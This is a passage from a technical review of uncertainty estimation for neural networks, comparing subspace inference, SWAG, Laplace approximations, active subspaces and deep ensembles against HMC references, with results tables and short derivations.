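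$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|w-v\| - \mathbb{E}\|w-w'\| - \mathbb{E}\|v-v'\|$$

In weight space, this distance was a poor indicator of performance. For SGLD it grew with the step size, although the largest steps gave the best predictions. By the same measure on predictions, the settings of a given method that came closest to HMC typically had that method's best coverage and accuracy.

That relation doesn't hold between methods. On the first problem, SWAG was among the three methods closest to HMC in function space, yet its coverage never exceeded 20%. Distance in function space is more sensitive to the center of a distribution than to its width. For a single Gaussian prediction with standard deviation s, an approximation with no spread has a squared distance of 0.47s. An approximation with the right spread but a center off by s scores slightly worse, at 0.54s, even though its 95% interval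 would contain 83% of the reference draws. A method can therefore be close to HMC in function space and still give intervals that are far too narrow, so a comparison with HMC should report the spread separately.

### Full sampling for some parameters, a subspace for the rest

A subspace posterior can come close to HMC if it has enough dimensions and the network is small. Dold, Rügamer and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Semi-structured Subspace Inference*, studied models that add a linear term to a neural network:

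$$\mu = x^{\top}\theta + \mathrm{network}(u)$$

In one of their examples, x is a patient's age, u is a photograph of a skin lesion, and the model predicts whether the lesion is malignant. A doctor may want to interpret the coefficient θ, so its uncertainty matters in its own right. They sampled θ and the network's weights jointly, restricting only the weights to a K-dimensional subspace.

They built the subspace from a Bézier curve rather than from SGD iterates. The curve is a smooth path whose shape is determined by K + 1 control points, which are weight vectors trained together. For each batch, they picked a random position on the curve, computed the network's loss there, and updated all the control points and θ. Training therefore lowers the loss along the whole curve. The subspace is the smallest flat one that contains the control points, so it also contains the curve.

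On a toy regression problem with a 337-weight network, inference in a two-dimensional subspace gave clearly narrower intervals than HMC, both near the data and away from it. With 12 dimensions, the intervals were almost the same as HMC's. The average test log-likelihood was 1.14 with two dimensions, 1.27 with 12 and 1.26 with HMC.

Dold and colleagues then simulated 50 datasets for each of several settings, using a network of the same form as the one they fitted. On average, the posterior mean of θ agreed with HMC's for every K from 2 to 16. The posterior standard deviation was too small at low K and approached HMC's as K grew. At K = 12 and K = 16, the coverage of the intervals for θ was not notably different from HMC's. However, the standard error of a 95% coverage estimated from 50 datasets is about three percentage points, which is too large to detect small differences.

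The results matched the reference less closely on real data. The reference was a set of published results from many chains that sampled all the weights of networks with three hidden layers of 16 units. The table gives the average test log-likelihood, where higher is better.

| Dataset | All weights | K = 2 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| airfoil | 0.92 | −0.28 | −0.19 |
| concrete | 0.26 | −0.53 | −0.55 |
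| diabetes | −1.18 | −2.40 | −1.21 |
| energy | 2.07 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| forest fires | −1.43 | −1.90 | −1.38 |
| yacht | 3.31 | −0.69 | 1.49 |

Dold and colleagues say their method is often very close to full sampling. With five dimensions, it is close on the diabetes and forest fires datasets, but the gaps on the other four are large. On airfoil, full sampling gave a typical outcome about three times the probability density that their method did. When they repeated the test with a single hidden layer of three units, the airfoil gap shrank to 0.09. Five dimensions may be too few for the larger network, since even the toy problem needed more. The reference also used many chains, which covered separate regions of good solutions that a subspace around one curve may miss.

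Dold and colleagues sampled at T = 1. Tempering the whole likelihood would also have widened the posterior of θ, which the subspace does not restrict, so they devised a way to temper only the network's part. This improved results marginally on the skin-lesion data, and they judged the improvement not worth the extra computation. This is weak evidence against tempering in general, because their other datasets were small and a posterior over a few coordinates is much wider with few examples.

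### The subspace closest to the full Laplace approximation

Faller and Martin asked which K directions best preserve the predictions of the full Laplace approximation. As before, Ψ is that approximation's covariance over all the weights, J holds the derivatives of the outputs, and Σ = JΨJᵀ is the epistemic covariance of the predictions. They looked for the P that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the entries of Σ_P and Σ.

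Σ_P has rank K at most, because only K coordinates can vary. By a standard theorem, the closest matrix of that rank to Σ keeps the K largest eigenvalues and sets the rest to zero. Let Λ hold those eigenvalues and U the matching eigenvectors. The best subspace given earlier, P = ΨJᵀU, achieves this minimum, as two short calculations show:

$$JP = \Sigma U = U\Lambda, \qquad P^{\top}\Psi^{-1}P = U^{\top}\Sigma U = \Lambda$$

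Substituting these into the formula for Σ_P gives UΛΛ⁻¹ΛUᵀ = UΛUᵀ. If the next eigenvalue is strictly smaller, this subspace is the only optimal one, although different coordinates can describe it.

For example, suppose two weights are independent under the posterior, with variances 4 and 1, and the two predictions are their sum and their difference. Each prediction has variance 5, their covariance is 3, and the eigenvalues of Σ are 8 and 2. The best single direction is the axis of the first weight. Keeping only that direction gives each prediction variance 4, so the trace is 8 out of 10.

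Where they could compute the full approximation, Faller and Martin also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its predictions to those of the subspace. For a single Gaussian prediction with the same mean under both, the divergence is ½(r − 1 − ln r), where r is the full predictive variance divided by the subspace's. In the example, with a noise variance of 1, r is 6/5 and the divergence is 0.009. If the subspace had no epistemic variance, r would be 6 and the divergence 1.6.

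The tests used networks with 12,458 to 18,690 weights. The optimal subspace, calculated from the test inputs, came close to the full approximation, though its dimension was a small fraction of the number of weights. Ranking the methods by trace gave nearly the same order as ranking them by divergence, which supports using the trace on larger networks.

The practical version, based on a layer-by-layer curvature estimate called KFAC, uses a sample of training inputs. For image classifiers, the sample was 100 images with ten outputs each, so the matrix to decompose was only 1,000 by 1,000. The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results for a nine-layer network with 668,234 weights and K = 450.

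| Method | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.038 | 0.289 |
| The 450 weights with the largest SWAG variance | 0.036 | 0.283 |
| KFAC low-rank subspace | 0.027 | 0.259 |

The standard errors are 0.001 or less, so the advantage of the low-rank subspace is clear. For the SWAG row, Faller and Martin used SWAG only to choose which individual weights could vary, and held the rest fixed. They didn't test a subspace built from principal components of the SGD trajectory. Each of those components combines nearly all the weights, so 450 of them could behave quite differently from 450 separate weights.

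The full approximation was too computationally demanding for this network, so the low ECE can't be taken as evidence of closeness to it. Faller and Martin could measure both closeness and calibration on corrupted images of handwritten digits, and the closest subspace was often not the best calibrated. With 100 dimensions, the KFAC subspace was the closest to the full approximation for all 15 types of corruption but had the lowest ECE for only five. On brightened images, its divergence from the full approximation was 0.445, compared with 1.587 for the weights chosen by SWAG, but its ECE was 0.062, compared with 0.009 for those weights and 0.008 for the single network. Faller and Martin suspect that the full approximation is poor on these images, in which case a closer subspace would reproduce its errors.

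### Does a good subspace remove the need for tempering?

Faller and Martin's results support omitting tempering in subspaces with a hundred or more dimensions, but not in the five-dimensional subspaces that Izmailov and colleagues used in 2019. Faller and Martin tested subspaces of 1 to 20 dimensions on a wine-quality dataset and found the approximation inadequate. They note that this agrees with the earlier finding that such small subspaces need a temperature.

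The number of directions matters more in classification than the earlier regression arithmetic suggests. In a two-class problem, let p_i be the predicted probability for training image i and f_i the raw score behind it. In the linearized Gaussian case at T = 1, K directions satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(f_i) \le K$$

If the network gives every one of 50,000 training images a probability of 0.999, p(1 − p) is about 0.001. With K = 450, the average variance of the raw scores can then be as high as 9. In the approximation that Faller and Martin use, a variance of 9 divides the scores by 2.1, which lowers confidence substantially. With K = 5, the variance is at most 0.1 and the scores shrink by only 2%. Without tempering, hundreds of directions can therefore improve calibration when five can't, even if those five are well chosen.

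They also set the posterior's scale differently, by choosing the prior's precision for each dataset to maximize an approximation to the probability of the training data. This is more conventional in Bayesian inference than tempering, but it also fits a number that controls the posterior's width. They did not compare their results with a tempered version, which might have reduced the ECE below 0.027.

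### Can one simply sample all the weights?

The best argument against restricting inference to a subspace is that sampling all the weights may now be practical. Sommer and Rügamer describe older samplers that took 10 or 100 times as long as training. Newer ones start each chain from a trained network, so they don't spend most of their time looking for a good region. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) combined such starting points with a sampler that uses a fixed number of gradient evaluations. The resulting method was faster than one based on NUTS and gave better uncertainty estimates, but large datasets remained a limitation.

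By 2026 there were results on larger problems. For a convolutional network with 73 million weights on CIFAR-10, Sommer and Rügamer cite an NLL of 0.31 with sampling and 0.56 with SWA. A calibration error similar to ECE was 0.005 with sampling and 0.014 with SWA. SWA is only the center of the usual subspace, so these results don't show how sampling compares with inference around that center. Theirs is a position paper, not a full survey, and its examples come from papers that propose or promote sampling methods, including their own.

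Sampling in a subspace now saves only a modest amount of computation. The earlier estimate was that 30 draws in the subspace take as much computation as 80 training epochs, while a full sampler takes about as long as the original training. A subspace saves no computation per draw at prediction time.

The subspace still has a large advantage in storage. For the 36-million-weight network, 1,000 full draws would take 144 GB, compared with under 1 GB for 1,000 draws in a five-dimensional subspace. Sommer and Rügamer recommend saving all or most of the draws on cheap disks and compressing them later, but they regard the computation needed to predict with so many draws as the main practical obstacle.

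Sampling now takes less compute, which also allows a better test of subspace inference. Researchers could sample all the weights of a medium-sized image classifier, build a subspace from its SGD iterates, and compare the mean and spread of the two methods' predictions at several values of K and T. They would need several independent chains because no sampler is certain to have converged, and a difference between the subspace and the reference would mean little unless it was larger than the differences between those chains.

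## Tests against deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is the main alternative to SWAG or subspace inference for anyone who has the compute for several full training runs. The comparisons below test SWAG, raw snapshots and other posteriors built around one solution. They don't include subspace inference itself, which has the same main limitation.

### Why one run stays in one region

Late in training, SGD's steps are too small to carry the weights across the high loss that separates one region of good solutions from the next. Snapshots from one run therefore share a region, while networks with different random starts end up in different ones. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) showed this difference by averaging weights in *How Good is a Single Basin?* They trained five 20-layer networks from different starts on CIFAR-100 and averaged their weights in random proportions. The averaged networks were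 68 percentage points less accurate than the original five. Averaging five snapshots from one long run raised accuracy by 3 points.

Part of this separation comes from the arbitrary order of hidden units. Lion and colleagues searched for reorderings that would bring the five networks into one region, but the averages were still 41 points less accurate than the members.

Ensemble members also differ in their predictions, which reordering can't change. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how much the networks disagreed about photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence among five networks, which is zero when the networks' predictions are identical.

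| Source of the five networks | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Different random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Snapshots of one run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian along five principal components of recent weights | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

The Gaussian along principal components is the closest match to a subspace built from SGD iterates. Networks sampled from it disagreed with each other less than a quarter as much as separately trained networks did. Its width depended only on the spread of the iterates, which shrinks as the learning rate falls, and the learning rate was normally halved every ten epochs. A tempered posterior over the same directions could be wider.

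A simple model shows what each kind of spread adds. Suppose a network's prediction differs from the average over all good networks by an amount common to its region, with variance V_b, plus an amount of its own, with variance V_w. Averaging J networks from each of R regions leaves a variance of

$$\frac{V_b}{R} + \frac{V_w}{RJ}$$

More draws from the same regions reduce only the second term. If the divergences above behaved like variances, about 60% of the total would be shared by all draws from a region. Unlimited draws from one region would then leave 60% of the variance, while two networks from separate regions would leave 50%. Ten networks from separate regions would leave 10%, and unlimited draws around each of the ten would leave 6%. Local draws should therefore help most when there are only one or two regions.

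### Snapshots and separate runs at the same cost

Lion and colleagues also compared the methods using equal compute for both training and prediction. For CIFAR-100, they trained one network for 190 epochs, then held the learning rate at 0.01 and saved another snapshot every 190 epochs. Five snapshots took as much training as five separate networks. They also tried a compromise between the two, in which five runs shared their first 40 epochs and then trained on the data in different orders. These runs still ended up in one region. The table gives test accuracy in percent. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

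| Dataset | Single network | Snapshots of one run | Runs with a shared start | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.01 | 94.00 | 94.17 | 94.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.44 | 74.95 | 75.92 | 78.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.36 | 58.36 | 59.83 | 62.85 |

On CIFAR-100, the snapshots achieved about a third of the ensemble's gain. They were taken 190 epochs apart instead of the usual one, so close spacing is unlikely to explain the gap.

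In a further experiment, Lion and colleagues trained networks within one region to imitate the members of a real deep ensemble, which raised the accuracy of the networks' averaged predictions on CIFAR-100 to 77.56%. They conclude that a single region contains enough diversity for a strong ensemble, although finding it required training the deep ensemble first. The evidence for diversity is weaker than that total suggests, because imitation raised the accuracy of the individual networks from 73.5% to 75.3% but did not increase the gain from averaging. That gain was 2.2 points with imitation, 2.4 without it, and 4.7 in the deep ensemble. Lion and colleagues reply that imitation barely improved an ordinary deep ensemble, so better individual networks may not fully explain the result.

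### MultiSWAG

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) combines the two kinds of spread in a method called MultiSWAG. It trains several networks separately, fits a SWAG posterior around each, and averages the predictions of 20 networks drawn from each posterior. The combined posterior is a mixture of Gaussians, each centered in a different region. Wilson and Izmailov state that training takes no longer than for a deep ensemble, but prediction with ten runs requires 200 networks. When that is too many, they propose MultiSWA, which keeps only the SWA network from each run.

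MultiSWAG and MultiSWA were tested with a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 images, using 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. With only a few training runs, both had lower negative log-likelihood than a deep ensemble with the same number of runs. On heavily blurred images, MultiSWAG kept a clear advantage over the ensemble even with many runs. Using simpler local methods, Fort and colleagues also found that sampling around each trained network and training several networks separately gave complementary gains.

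MultiSWAG outperforms deep ensembles for the same number of training runs, but it uses 20 times as many networks to predict. MultiSWA's gain with few runs is therefore more impressive, since it needs no extra computation at prediction. Both results are in NLL, so part of the improvement may come from accuracy.

Wilson and Izmailov argue that a deep ensemble approximates Bayesian model averaging, often better than a posterior around one solution does. They compared approximations on a small regression problem, using HMC to get a nearly exact answer. An ensemble of 50 separately trained networks came closer to that answer than a mean-field Gaussian, which was far too confident between clusters of data. They didn't include SWAG in that comparison.

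### Local sampling with little effect

Holodnak and Wollaber obtained a less favorable result a year later. They combined up to 16 networks on CIFAR-10, taken either from separate training runs or from successive cycles of one run, with the learning rate raised again at the start of each cycle. Around each network, they tried the end-of-epoch snapshots described earlier and two approximate posteriors over the last layer, with all other weights fixed. They fitted one posterior by variational inference and sampled the other with NUTS, keeping ten draws per network. For NUTS, they used a weighted subset of at most 1,500 training examples, chosen to approximate the full likelihood.

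Adding networks improved the Brier score in every setup, but exploring around each one made little difference. Last-layer inference generally matched ordinary SGD. NUTS did better in ensembles of 20-layer residual networks and worse in cyclic runs of a VGG network. Accuracy rose almost steadily with the number of networks, while ECE was sometimes lowest at about three networks and rose as more were added.

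Holodnak and Wollaber conclude that these simple methods produce too little diversity within a region, not that exploring a region is useless. As a next step, they suggest running subspace inference around each ensemble member. Their snapshots are weak evidence about SWAG because they collected them at a learning rate of 0.0001, a hundredth of the rate in the VGG-16 run, and the iterates should spread far less at the lower rate.

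### The ranking reverses as the ensemble grows

Jordahn and colleagues ran a much more thorough test, training 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture. They formed ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 networks, using 30 random combinations for each size, and compared five versions: plain ensembles, SWA, SWAG, a Laplace approximation over the last layer, and the same approximation refined by a normalizing flow similar to RealNVP. The Bayesian versions used 200 draws in total, divided equally among the ensemble members. The table gives each method's average rank by test NLL, where 1 is best and 5 is worst.

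| Method | 1 network | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWA | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Last-layer Laplace with flow | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

SWAG is the best choice for one network and keeps a small lead up to five. Plain ensembles are best from ten networks on. They already lead at five when ranked by ECE, with an average rank of 1.9 against 3.4 for SWAG.

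Large ensembles differ little in NLL. On CIFAR-10 with 20 members, SWAG scored 0.143 and plain networks 0.139 for the 16-layer architecture. For the 28-layer one, SWAG scored 0.127 and plain networks 0.120. On the molecular dataset QM9, SWAG beat the plain ensemble, but SWA did better still, so the gain there came from averaging weights rather than from sampling around the average.

Jordahn and colleagues ruled out too few draws and poor weighting of the members as explanations, since scores stopped improving by 200 draws and fitted member weights were almost equal. The width of the local posteriors mattered more. For the 16-layer image networks, multiplying the covariance by a factor below 1 improved the likelihood in nearly every case. On CIFAR-10 with five or ten members, SWAG with an intermediate width beat both the plain ensemble and SWAG at full width. A local posterior can therefore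 still help in an ensemble, but it should be narrower than the one that suits a single network.

### Why averaging calibrated networks makes them underconfident

Jordahn and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from tuning each network separately, because an average of calibrated networks can be underconfident. A short argument shows why. Let p_r(c) be the probability that network r gives to class c. For any input,

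$$\max_c \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} p_r(c) \;\le\; \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\max_c p_r(c)$$

The ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members. If every member is calibrated, that average equals the members' average accuracy. The ensemble is usually more accurate than its members, so it is then underconfident by at least the gain in accuracy. Ordinary networks are overconfident, so averaging a few of them improves calibration at first, but averaging more can make the ensemble underconfident. The ECE values on CIFAR-100 follow this pattern.

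| Method | 1 network | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks | 0.066 | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| SWAG | 0.020 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.073 | 0.079 |

The accuracy of the SWAG version rises by 5.0 percentage points as the number of networks increases from one to 20, and this rise accounts for most of its final error of 7.9 points. The same mechanism probably explains why Holodnak and Wollaber found the lowest ECE at about three networks.

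Applying temperature scaling after averaging, with τ below 1, could correct much of this error. Ashukha and colleagues show that temperature scaling can also change how methods rank. On ImageNet, averaging a deep ensemble's predictions over randomly altered copies of each test image lowered the log-likelihood without temperature scaling but raised it with scaling.

Jordahn and colleagues compared unscaled predictions. On CIFAR-100, the 20-member SWAG ensemble was slightly more accurate than the plain one (79.4% against 79.2%) but had a higher NLL (0.772 against 0.755), so scaling both might reverse their NLL ranking. A reversal is less likely for the 28-layer networks on CIFAR-10, where the plain ensemble was more accurate and both were already well calibrated. The finding that local posteriors make large ensembles worse may therefore depend partly on leaving the predictions unscaled.

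### The same amount of training

Jordahn and colleagues ran SWAG for 100 epochs on their 16-layer networks, which roughly doubled the training. A SWAG ensemble therefore takes about as much training as a plain ensemble with twice as many members, not counting the search for a learning rate.

| Approximate training | Networks | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 NLL | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
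| 200 epochs | 1 with SWAG | 0.180 | 0.009 | 0.960 | 0.020 |
| 200 epochs | 2 plain | 0.175 | 0.014 | 0.885 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 epochs | 5 with SWAG | 0.149 | 0.015 | 0.802 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 epochs | 10 plain | 0.143 | 0.009 | 0.770 | 0.044 |
| 2,000 epochs | 10 with SWAG | 0.145 | 0.018 | 0.782 | 0.073 |
| 2,000 epochs | 20 plain | 0.139 | 0.009 | 0.755 | 0.049 |

Plain networks have the lower NLL in every pair. SWAG has a clearly lower ECE only for the smallest amount of training on CIFAR-10.

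SWAG does have an advantage when it adds little training. The 28-layer networks took up to 200 epochs to train, and SWAG added only 25. One network with SWAG reached an NLL of 0.146 in about 225 epochs, while two plain networks reached 0.161 in 400. Five networks with SWAG reached 0.130, and five plain ones 0.134. But searching for a learning rate takes 525 epochs per network, enough to train two and a half more plain networks. So SWAG's advantage for networks that take long to train depends on already having a good learning rate.

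### The same amount of prediction

Separate networks have a larger advantage when prediction accounts for most of the computation. One SWAG posterior with 200 draws runs 200 networks per input, ten times as many as a 20-member plain ensemble, yet the ensemble had lower NLL on all five problems. A SWAG posterior with 100 stored deviations also takes about five times as much memory as 20 networks. Using 30 draws, which Maddox and colleagues found sufficient, would reduce the computation but not the memory.

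Ashukha and colleagues proposed scoring each method by the number of independently trained networks whose ensemble would perform equally well. Most of the popular techniques they tested needed dozens of draws to match an ensemble of only a few networks. In tests by Jordahn and colleagues, one SWAG posterior was equivalent, by unscaled NLL, to between one and two networks on four problems and to between two and five for the 28-layer network.

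A fair comparison at equal storage would match subspace inference with five directions against a six-member ensemble. With 30 draws, subspace inference would still need five times as much computation per prediction as that ensemble.

SWAG compares much better with deep ensembles on ECE alone. On CIFAR-10, one SWAG posterior had ECEs of 0.009 and 0.006 with the two architectures, compared with 0.009 and 0.007 for an ensemble of 20 plain networks. A single run can therefore be as well calibrated as a large ensemble on images like those it was trained on, even though its predictions are less accurate.

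### Calibration under distribution shift

The extra training runs matter more when test inputs differ from the training data. The more Fort and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the more the disagreement among separately trained networks exceeded that among networks sampled around one solution. Averaging similar predictions can't reduce overconfidence much, which would explain why ensembles do better on such images. On ImageNet, local sampling again added to the benefit of separate starts, but Fort and colleagues observed smaller relative gains from it when the individual networks had converged to better solutions.

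Jordahn and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could distinguish familiar inputs from those in another dataset. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input receives higher uncertainty than a familiar one. In ensembles of 10 or 20, local posteriors still improved detection very slightly, but worsened scores on familiar data. The best local method varied between problems.

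In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, a SWAG posterior from one run was worse at detecting unfamiliar data than a five-member ensemble. The table gives the AUROC for each method, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | SWAG | Five-member ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult intensive-care records | Newborns | 0.634 | 0.738 |
| Beijing air quality | Guangzhou air quality | 0.585 | 0.730 |
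| Film reviews | News articles | 0.613 | 0.657 |

SWAG also had a worse NLL than a single ordinary network on the familiar hospital records (0.359 against 0.284) and film reviews (0.556 against 0.490). *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* does report one large advantage for SWAG, on the Beijing data, where its intervals covered 97% of outcomes and the ensemble's covered only 31%. The ensemble's members probably predicted a mean without a noise variance, so their intervals would reflect only the disagreement among the five networks. An ensemble that also predicts the noise variance could have much better coverage.

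### When a single run is still reasonable

A single-run method makes most sense when there is enough compute to continue the first training run briefly but not to complete a second. The 28-layer network is the clearest example, if a suitable learning rate is known. Wilson and Izmailov likewise accept that methods confined to one region may be preferable when compute is limited. If the only goal is to correct confidence on familiar inputs, temperature scaling takes less compute and is the better method to try first.

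Memory can also limit the number of networks. In that case, Jordahn and colleagues recommend considering a posterior over part of the network, such as the last layer, which adds little storage. They recommend against SWAG because its stored deviations often take more memory than additional ensemble members would. A subspace with five directions falls between the two in memory use and takes as much space as six networks, but nobody has shown in these tests that it predicts better than an ensemble of six.

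## Controlled comparisons of ways to choose the subspace

Averaging predictions from networks that disagree moderately, for almost any reason, makes overconfident predictions less confident, so a subspace method can score well even if the SGD iterates don't help. Testing whether they help requires changing only the projection basis P while keeping the network and inference method the same. Few studies do this, and some of those leave out directions from SGD iterates.

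### Random, trajectory and curve directions

Izmailov and colleagues compared three bases for the 164-layer network on CIFAR-100. The random basis consists of K vectors of normal noise in weight space, each rescaled to length 1, and takes almost no computation to build. The trajectory basis comes from the SVD of the snapshots.

The curve basis uses two networks, w₀ and w₁, trained from different random initializations. The loss is high on the straight line between them, but a bent path of nearly constant low loss usually connects them. To find this path, one fixes its ends at w₀ and w₁ and trains the bend to lower the average loss along it. The subspace is the plane through the two ends and the midpoint of the curve, centered halfway between w₀ and w₁. Training both networks and the curve takes about three times as long as training one network.

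| Method | NLL | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWA network alone | 0.737 | 80.19 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 0.677 | 80.19 |
| Random directions | 0.686 | 80.17 |
| Trajectory directions | 0.665 | 80.54 |
| Curve | 0.649 | 81.55 |

Random directions achieve about 70% of the improvement in NLL that trajectory directions do, with no change in accuracy, so most of the benefit on this network doesn't depend on SGD having found special directions. The trajectory basis is still clearly better than the random one, because the gap between them is large compared with the standard deviations between runs, which were about 0.005. The curve has the best scores, but it uses a second independently trained network, so part of its gain probably comes from acting as a small ensemble.

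Some of the difference between random and trajectory directions may come from the lengths of the vectors. The trajectory vectors have lengths proportional to the singular values, while the random ones all have length 1, and both used a temperature of 5,000. At that temperature the prior can largely determine how far the weights move, and the vectors' lengths set the prior's width in weight space. Tuning this width separately for each basis would have made the comparison fairer.

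The paper's text describes the random and trajectory subspaces as five-dimensional, but the heading of the results table gives ten dimensions. The doubtful slice-sampling NLL mentioned earlier matches the NLL for random directions to four decimal places, while the accuracy next to it is the one for trajectory directions. Someone probably copied the random NLL into the wrong table, in which case the comparison above is correct.

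The second test was a regression problem with one output and 400 data points in three separate clusters. The predictive intervals hardly widened away from the data with ten random directions, but they did widen with ten trajectory directions and adapted most with the two-dimensional curve. Izmailov and colleagues judged this from plots, without an HMC reference, so the test doesn't show which intervals had the right width.

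### Why random directions miss the gaps

A short calculation suggests why random directions behave this way. Suppose the network is linear in its weights near the center, with gradient g_i for the output at training input i and g* at a new input. A random unit vector in d dimensions has an average squared overlap of |g|²/d with any gradient g. If the prior is broad and the training gradients point in many different directions, K random directions give the new prediction an epistemic variance of roughly

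$$\frac{KTv}{N}\cdot\frac{|g_*|^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |g_i|^2}$$

where v is the noise variance. The number of directions d cancels. The variance depends on the length of the new gradient and not on where it points, so an input unlike any in the training set gets wide intervals only if its gradient happens to be long.

A more useful direction would barely affect the training outputs but strongly affect the new one. The training data would then barely constrain the coordinate along that direction, and the intervals would widen where they should. A random vector almost always includes some component that the training data constrain tightly, so the weights can't move far along the vector. Trajectory directions tend to follow the weights' slow movement where the loss curves gently, which may be why they did better in the gaps.

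### Directions that change the output most

Active subspaces use the network's sensitivity instead of its training history. Jantre, Urban and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Active Subspaces for Effective and Scalable Uncertainty Quantification*, construct them as follows:

1. Pick a random training input x_m.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the trained weights.
3. Compute the gradient g_m of the network's output at x_m with respect to these perturbed weights.
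4. Repeat M times, put the gradients side by side as the columns of a matrix, and take its SVD.
5. Keep the K leading directions as the projection basis.

The leading directions are those along which small changes to the weights alter the output most, averaged over the inputs and the perturbations. A second version by Jantre and colleagues uses the loss instead of the output and also works for networks with several outputs.

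In a linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient with respect to the weights is the input (x₁, x₂), so the active directions are the principal components of the inputs. With squared error, these are also the directions of highest curvature. For small perturbations in a neural network, the output version of the active subspace therefore selects nearly the same directions as the curvature basis of Edeling and Coveney. An SVD of SGD snapshots tends to select directions of low curvature instead.

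Jantre and colleagues compared both versions of the active subspace with a subspace built from trajectory directions, using the same center. They first fitted a wavy function of one variable in five settings with different noise levels, numbers of data points and network sizes. Each subspace had 20 dimensions, and they sampled the coordinates with NUTS. Both active subspaces gave intervals close to those from inference over all the weights. The trajectory subspace gave narrower intervals, especially in the three settings with the smallest network.

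This is the most direct evidence against trajectory directions, but it also comes from plots. The prior is one possible cause. If the trajectory vectors had lengths proportional to their singular values, a prior of fixed width would keep the networks close to the center along the later, shorter vectors. Jantre and colleagues also do not describe any tempering.

The differences nearly vanish on real data. The next table covers five UCI datasets, with variational inference in every subspace and 20 random splits.

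| Dataset | Log-likelihood: trajectory | Active, output | Active, loss | Coverage of 95% intervals: trajectory | Active, output | Active, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boston | −2.73 | −2.76 | −2.72 | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| concrete | −3.09 | −3.05 | −3.04 | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| energy | −2.39 | −2.41 | −2.35 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| naval | 5.55 | 5.58 | 5.56 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| yacht | −0.59 | −0.89 | −0.94 | 98% | 99% | 99% |

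The output version of the active subspace had a better likelihood than the trajectory basis on only two of the five datasets, although Jantre and colleagues conclude that active subspaces have better likelihoods. Most differences are small compared with the variation between splits, and the largest, on yacht, favors the trajectory basis. Active directions have better coverage on concrete, but Izmailov and colleagues got 93% there with trajectory directions, variational inference and a tuned temperature. The three-point difference between bases is therefore no larger than the effect of other choices.

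### Compressing the search for active directions

Storing the gradients limits the size of the network. For 30 million weights, 128 gradients in 32-bit numbers take about 15 GB. In *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference*, Flynn, Jantre and colleagues avoid this by randomly assigning each weight a sign and one of R groups. The weights in a group share one coordinate. If a group has four weights with signs +, −, + and +, moving its coordinate by 1 changes them by ½, −½, ½ and ½. Dividing by two, the square root of the group's size, preserves distances.

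The rest of the procedure stays the same, but each gradient now has R entries instead of millions. With R = 256, the 128 gradients take 131 kB. The method finds the K leading directions in this smaller space and converts them back to changes in the full set of weights.

The compressed method can only find the best directions within a random R-dimensional subspace. In a network with 10,000 weights, a random 256-dimensional subspace contains on average 2.6% of the squared length of any given direction, so the method misses most of each true active direction. As a control, Flynn and colleagues also tried K random directions within the compressed space. They used 16 directions, NUTS and five random splits of each dataset.

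| Dataset | NLL: random | Active | Compressed active | Coverage of 95% intervals: random | Active | Compressed active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| airfoil | 3.02 | 3.02 | 3.02 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| boston | 3.00 | 2.97 | 2.96 | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| concrete | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| energy | 2.53 | 2.50 | 2.49 | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| yacht | 3.75 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 96% | 98% | 98% |

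Coverage differs noticeably only on the energy dataset, where it varied by four points between splits with random directions. Compression made almost no difference, which suggests that these problems don't require finding the exact active directions.

The networks also predicted poorly, which makes the test less sensitive. The typical error was about 8 to 9 on yacht and 10 on concrete, compared with about 1 and 5 in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments. With errors that large, most of the interval's width has to come from the estimated noise, so coverage can be close to 95% whichever way the weights vary.

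Flynn and colleagues also varied the number of directions K from 1 to 32 on the energy dataset. As K increased, the NLL improved at first and then leveled off. With K fixed at 8, they compressed a network of about 10,000 weights by factors from 1.2 to 1,250. With active directions, the NLL stayed close to that of the uncompressed network over a wide range of factors, while random directions gave a worse NLL under heavy compression.

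The standard construction ran out of memory above about 30 million weights, while the compressed one reached 500 million. That test measured memory use but not calibration. The largest network with published predictions had 45 million weights and a single input variable, and its intervals widened in a gap between the training points. None of these experiments included directions from SGD iterates.

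### When random directions catch up

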